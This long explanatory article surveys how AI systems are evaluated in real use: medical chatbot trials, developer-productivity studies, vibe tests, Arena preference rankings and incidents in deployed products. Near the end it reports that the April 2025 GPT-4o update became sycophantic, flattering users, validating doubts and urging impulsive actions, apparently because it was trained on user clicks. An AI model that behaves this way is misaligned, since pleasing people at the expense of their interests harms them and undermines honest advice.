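The scoring may exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more. For the course of action, where each answer was a single option, the gap was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant. However, list length can't explain why the models failed to improve people's decisions.

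### Where the correct answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked how often a relevant condition came up during the conversations:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

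On average, the rate fell by 26 points when the models had to rely on what participants told them. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer, so the larger drop came after the model had made a correct suggestion.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

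To see what was going wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the user had given enough information in the first message and by the end of the conversation, whether the model's suggestions were accurate, and whether the user followed them. In 16 of the 30, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

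The models made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised the user who also said that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and advised the other, who had not said this, to lie down in a dark room.

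This reading is a small human-labelled sample, and it explains an otherwise puzzling aggregate result. Thirty conversations out of 1,800 are too few to give precise rates. By the Wilson formula, 16 out of 30 is compatible with a true share between 36% and 70%. But the sample is enough to show that incomplete first messages are common, which suggests that the model should ask more questions before it answers.

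### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then tested whether methods without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 pairs of scores to compare. The exam score was higher than participants' accuracy on the course of action in 26 pairs, and their accuracy on conditions in all 30. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

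The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results. This evidence is weaker because some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain), and scores based on so few questions are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything.

The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They were also unrealistically consistent, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none. Simulated results predicted human ones only weakly for the course of action and not at all for conditions. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would probably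 have overestimated how well it worked with real people.

The data are from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. The participants were paid £2.25 each to play a role. A real patient knows where it hurts without looking it up, but may be frightened or in a hurry. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too. A newer model may well ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but its exam score is poor evidence that it does. The control group would also be different today, because search engines now often show AI-written answers.

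### Trials that found benefits

Other users have benefited greatly from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings to mention and can often tell whether a suggestion fits, so they are less likely to have the two problems that Bean and colleagues found. The sample is small, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance.

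In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before they see a specialist and writes a report for the doctor. With this design, patients don't need to know which symptoms matter, and a doctor interprets the suggested diagnoses. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China.

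Consultations took 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without, a reduction of 28.7%. Doctors spent about 0.2 minutes longer reading the reports, so they saved about a minute per patient overall. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, which was more than the consultation time they saved. However, they rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). Patients who used the chatbot alone did as well as those whom staff helped.

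Doctors' ratings of how well the referral helped to coordinate care rose from 1.73 to 3.69. The control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, which makes this difference less impressive. Patients and doctors also knew whether the chatbot had been involved, which may have influenced their ratings. The main outcomes were time and ratings, so they don't show whether patients became healthier.

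Teaching people how to use a chatbot may help too. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a health chatbot to 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, and half of them also got short lessons on using it, with videos of 30 seconds or less. Evaluators who read the conversations without knowing who had taken the lessons scored people's awareness of their health needs at 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. The group with lessons also had longer conversations. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial is evidence for the lessons, not for the chatbot itself.

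### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' health

The largest of these medical trials, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya and followed them after they went home. GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomised the 103 clinicians instead of the patients because a clinician who learned something from the model with one patient would still know it when treating the next.

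Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The direction of the result probably changed because patients in the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Random assignment balances groups less reliably with only 103 clinicians, so the adjusted figure deserves more weight.

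The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Their result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

The quality of documented care improved. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits found that clinicians with the AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of all the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified.

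A benchmark from an overlapping team would have led most readers to expect a better result from the trial. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had doctors rate answers to 507 written cases from Kenyan nurses without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written each answer. Five models scored higher than the clinicians in nine of 11 areas. For accuracy and expert knowledge, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.73 out of 5 and the clinicians 2.76. The benchmark used different models and clinicians from the trial, and over half of its clinicians had less than a year's experience. Even without these differences, better answers to written cases would not necessarily mean fewer treatment failures, especially when 98% of patients have no treatment failure anyway.

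*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that are easy to link to the model, such as the quality of notes, and outcomes that matter more but depend on many other things, such as deaths. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death.

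### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR tested whether AI makes programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real project tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not inflate the results by splitting one job into several.

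They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours, between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

and found S = +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The tasks took longer with AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure allows for this.

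Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, though they thought it had taken 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But a developer can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may make the time seem shorter, though the researchers found no clear evidence that this explains the slowdown.

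Hand labels also helped to explain the average slowdown in this trial. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 of those hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, the researchers found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines.

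These conditions are unusual, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from them. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an earlier trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. That task was small and similar to a lot of code in the model's training data. The two results are compatible if AI helps more with small, self-contained jobs than with a large project the developer knows well.

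### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown from the first trial is probably out of date.

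METR also considers the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made recruitment harder by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving will be about 7%, even though a fair coin flip decides which of the remaining seven tasks are done with AI.

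Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a worse problem, because the tasks completed with AI and those completed without it may no longer be comparable. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

An outside reanalysis supports the concern about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers evidently had some idea of where AI would help, and they were most likely to hold those tasks back from the experiment.

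METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks but make recruitment even harder.

### Felt and measured speed since then

People now report much larger gains than in 2025. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

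Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than the 4% and 18% reductions in the follow-up experiment. Some of the difference may be real, since the survey covered different people and slightly later tools, and the experiment missed the tasks where AI helps most. But METR has reasons to doubt the size of the claims. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could check public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

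Records of output do not rely on people's memory, but they have no control group. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because in the 2025 trial developers with AI produced 47% more lines of code for each hour of forecast work and still took longer to finish.

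## Informal impressions and preference votes

The developers in METR's study thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down, so people can be badly wrong about a tool they have just used. People can also notice things that scores don't measure. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its testers correctly felt that something was off about the model.

The best argument for vibe-testing is that people look for qualities most benchmarks leave out, such as whether an answer is clear, fits the job at hand and seems trustworthy. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 volunteers how they test models. Of the volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, mostly by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit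 with their workflow (41%). Most (86%) had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the survey probably overstates how common vibe-testing is.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models to pick out each informal test and checked the results by hand. They concluded that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer. For example, a nurse and a programmer might both want a script that tidies a spreadsheet. The nurse would mention that they had never run a script and would value step-by-step instructions, while the programmer would paste in existing code and want a short answer that fits it.

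### Automating a vibe test

Itzhak and colleagues then built a program that imitates both habits. It turns a short description of a user into a profile, rewrites benchmark questions as that user might ask them, and has model judges compare two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, that answer wins. Otherwise the judges compare qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, weighted by how much the user cares about each.

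They tried four invented users on 100 short programming problems. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first model in each pair won, with the original questions and then with the personalised ones:

| Pair | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 v GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
| GPT-5.1 v GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
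| Gemini 3 Pro v Gemma 3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B v Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

In five of the 16 cases, a statistically significant preference for one model became a significant preference for the other. Rewording the questions without adding anything about the user never caused such a reversal. The benchmark's own tests would have shown little difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, since both solved roughly nine in ten of the original problems.

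GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers that go straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. With the original questions, only the judges were told that the user was a beginner. The personalised questions included that information, so part of the shift comes from GPT-5.1 adjusting its answers to what the user wanted. People who explain what they need benefit more from this than people who type only a question.

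The judging is the study's weak point. Six graduate students compared a small sample of answers, and on the original questions they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time. They made only eight comparisons on the personalised questions, which produced the reversals, and the result was inconclusive. GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges of its own answers. When the researchers excluded judges that were also being compared, most of the pattern remained, but GPT-5.1's share against GPT-OSS-20B for the advanced user fell from 58% to 40%. The study makes it plausible that the best model depends on who is asking, but five in 16 is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

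### Giving impressions names and numbers

People who use two models for a while can often tell which one wrote an answer without being able to say how. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds and measures such differences. GPT-4o first reads small batches of questions with both models' answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then score each pair of answers on each trait, giving 1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if lower and 0 if there is no difference. Each scores every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and its score counts as 0 if its verdict depends on the order.

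To be useful, a trait must be one the judges agree on, separate the models, and help predict which answer people prefer. The system measures separation by the average score. If one model is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs and less friendly in 10, friendliness scores (50 − 10) / 100, or 0.4. The system drops traits that score below 0.05 or on which the judges hardly agree. It then proposes new traits for the pairs where the remaining traits did not identify the model, and repeats the process.

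Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to votes between Llama 3 70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to like these traits. The abstract reports 80% accuracy for identifying the model and 61% for predicting the preferred answer, but the results table shows that these figures come from different versions of the method. The version that identified the model 80.34% of the time predicted only 59.34% of preferences. The version that predicted 61.11% of preferences used ten general traits that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any of the answers, and it identified the model 72.10% of the time.

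Guessing would be right about half the time in both tasks, so traits of style were useful for telling the models apart but of little use for predicting votes. For image captions, the system predicted 89% of preferences, but those preferences came from model judges.

VibeCheck can also miss the most important differences. In an earlier study, 200 people compared answers by GPT-3.5 with answers by human experts and summarised how they differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts. Separate runs can also produce different traits, so a developer who wants to track a trait over time should first settle on a definition and keep it the same.

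### From votes to ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects impressions on a much larger scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, 2024) describes the original design, in which visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models, vote for the answer they prefer, and only then learn the models' names. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

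A simple win rate would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating. If A's rating is a and B's is b, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

This is the same curve as in the Epoch index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1, so a − b = ln 1.5 = 0.41 and b − c = ln 3 = 1.10. A's lead over C is the sum, 1.50, which gives A an 82% chance of beating C, even though no votes compared them directly. On the chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, if C is set at 1,000, B is at 1,191 and A is at 1,261.

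With hundreds of models, no set of ratings fits all the results exactly, so Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. With only 100 votes between A and B, A's 70-point lead could be anywhere from 3 to 144 points. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

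The method assumes that voters' preferences fit a single ranking. This assumption may fail if, for example, programmers prefer system A to system B and writers prefer B to A, because the ratings then depend on how many of each group vote. A vote ranking is still an aggregate score, but it summarises impressions instead of marked answers.

### Style control and category rankings

Visitors may vote for an answer because it is long and well laid out. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

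chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g × z)))

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and g is the effect of length, which the program estimates from the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Headings, bold text and lists have similar terms.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and A's answers are always three times as long. The relative length difference z is then (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If the weight on length, g, is 0.6, length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.41 gap in log-odds. With answers of equal length, A would win only about 53% of the time.

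On the real data, length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Claude's rise addressed a common complaint that it ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features.

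The adjustment for length can also go too far. A longer answer may be better because it explains the reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that votes alone can't separate this effect from a preference for length itself. Beginners may want exactly the long explanations that the formula discounts. The adjusted and raw rankings therefore measure different things, and someone choosing a model for teaching may prefer the raw one.

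Other biases have since emerged. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

A category ranking applies the same calculation to only the votes on one kind of prompt, so it is a slice of the overall ranking. Since November 2025, Arena has had eight occupational categories, including medicine and law, and an Expert ranking for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Because the Expert ranking uses so few votes, its margins of error are roughly four times as wide as they would be with all the votes. The categories are based on the prompt, so a vote in the medical category may come from a doctor or from someone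 with no medical training.

### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favouring a few large companies, after studying 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their own models seemed to appear too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, mainly criticised private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased variants under false names, see how each scored and publish only the best. In data from January to March 2025, the paper counted 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

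Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because the winner has usually been lucky. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of two identical variants will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine in between.

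Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. The data are valuable because developers can train on them. When the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning rose from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

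LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that the site's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It points out that ArenaHard uses a model judge and 500 fixed questions, so its results are weak evidence about live votes. It also attributes the gap between the two identical entries to ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who may choose the higher score still benefits from the noise.

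The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. New votes do dilute the bias, but half of it remains when a model has as many votes after the choice as before it.

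LMArena's figures and the paper's were closer than they seemed. LMArena complained that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the paper's figure is 38.6%.

Private testing also helps developers learn what voters like, and this advantage doesn't fade as new votes come in. LMArena's operators wrote in a statement reported by The Decoder that if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is true if voters like what users need.

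Arena has changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release, and it now keeps a public list of retired models. Since July 2025, it has also given less weight to battles that occur very often. But Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a model.

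### Llama 4 Maverick

A model's leaderboard rank can be a poor guide to the version people get. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on a leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

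In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised to please voters. LMArena also released over 2,000 of the entry's battles for inspection and added the public version to the site. Under Arena's current rules, a developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

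In this case informal impressions were more useful than the ranking. The votes may well have been an accurate record of what people thought of the customised model, but only people who tried the public model could notice that the two didn't match. A buyer can check for a mismatch by spending an hour with the exact version on sale.

### How few votes can change first place

The top of the ranking can also depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to replace the leader, one version of GPT-4, with another version, and removing three changed the top five.

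In both deciding votes, the second-placed GPT-4 lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating nine times as much as a win raises it. One visitor who clicked the wrong button or had unusual taste could therefore affect the ratings more than several who voted as expected.

Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so their result is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and a list has to put one of them first. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games likewise changed the top team in a basketball rating. The result is a good reason to ignore small differences at the top, but it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 100 points.

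The ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the better questions and judges are the likely reason. MT-bench also compares only six models, so near ties are less likely.

Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger than stray votes. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings. Arena now removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns and votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name.

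### What a vote can measure

Arena's voters choose to visit the site, bring their own questions and usually decide soon after reading the answers. Their votes are good evidence of which answers such people like at first sight. This may be close to what a company building a chatbot for casual conversation needs to know.

A preference vote is much weaker evidence of correctness, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer. The exceptions include jokes, which a voter can judge completely, and short programs, which a voter can run. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In a fluent paragraph, a wrong fact is easier to miss than a grammatical mistake.

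Arena has begun to collect other evidence for longer tasks. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models by what happens while people work with them, including whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These measures are better evidence than a first impression, but they also need checking. One originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026, but it still depends on users noticing mistakes.

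More votes don't solve this problem. If a million parents compared two answers about how much ibuprofen to give a child, the result would show precisely which answer they found clearer and more reassuring, but one pharmacist would be a better judge of whether the dose was right.

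## Incidents in deployed products

Companies also rely on users' preferences when they decide whether to release a new version of a model. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a randomly chosen share of its users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares how the two groups behave. With enough users, the test can detect even small effects, but the company can compare only what it records, such as thumbs-up clicks and how often people come back.

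### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

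OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. Results generally looked good on the offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

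The company had to weigh good numbers against an unease that nobody had measured. It relied on the numbers because users had reacted positively, and later described this as "the wrong call".

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* is based on interviews with employees. It reports that users of the new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, were more likely to return daily, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, which matters because a specific complaint is much easier to turn into a test.

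The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it used some of the same information as the training. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals, the scores that make a model more likely to repeat well-rated answers. A model trained to earn clicks will probably do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks probably made the sycophancy worse by favouring agreeable answers.

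In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting a job may click thumbs-up immediately but regret the decision a month later, after the A/B test has ended.

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no evaluation of sycophancy. A small labelled slice could have tested the experts' impression. For example, staff could have collected 200 messages in which someone describes a bad plan and asks for support, and labellers could have marked whether each version of the model endorsed the plan. If the old version had endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, the 15-point difference, with a margin of error of about 7 points, would have been much harder to overrule than their impression alone.

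This does not show that testers' impressions should always decide whether an update is released. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, and a company that held back every update somebody disliked would release very few.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

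### Faults in part of the traffic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models, which had not themselves changed.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug occasionally made models produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Whether this happened depended on technical details such as how many requests a server was processing together, so the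 same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

At first, 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so if those requests had failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the average failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 points. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nevertheless had at least one message misrouted. These figures are compatible because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the chances were not independent, and some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

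Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its answer could still pass. Engineers also struggled to find examples, since privacy rules restrict their access to conversations that users haven't reported. The complaints were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms.

Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added checks for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on live systems. That is probably the most important change for the first bug, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that requests are going to the wrong server.

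### When users noticed first

Claude Code had further trouble in 2026, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported wildly different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the software around the model:

| In effect | Change | Result for users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits, but less intelligent answers |
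| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write shorter messages | Worse code |

The evaluations failed in a different way each time. Evaluations of the first change correctly showed a small loss of intelligence and a large saving in time, but Anthropic misjudged which its users cared about more. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use did not catch the bug in the second change, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions.

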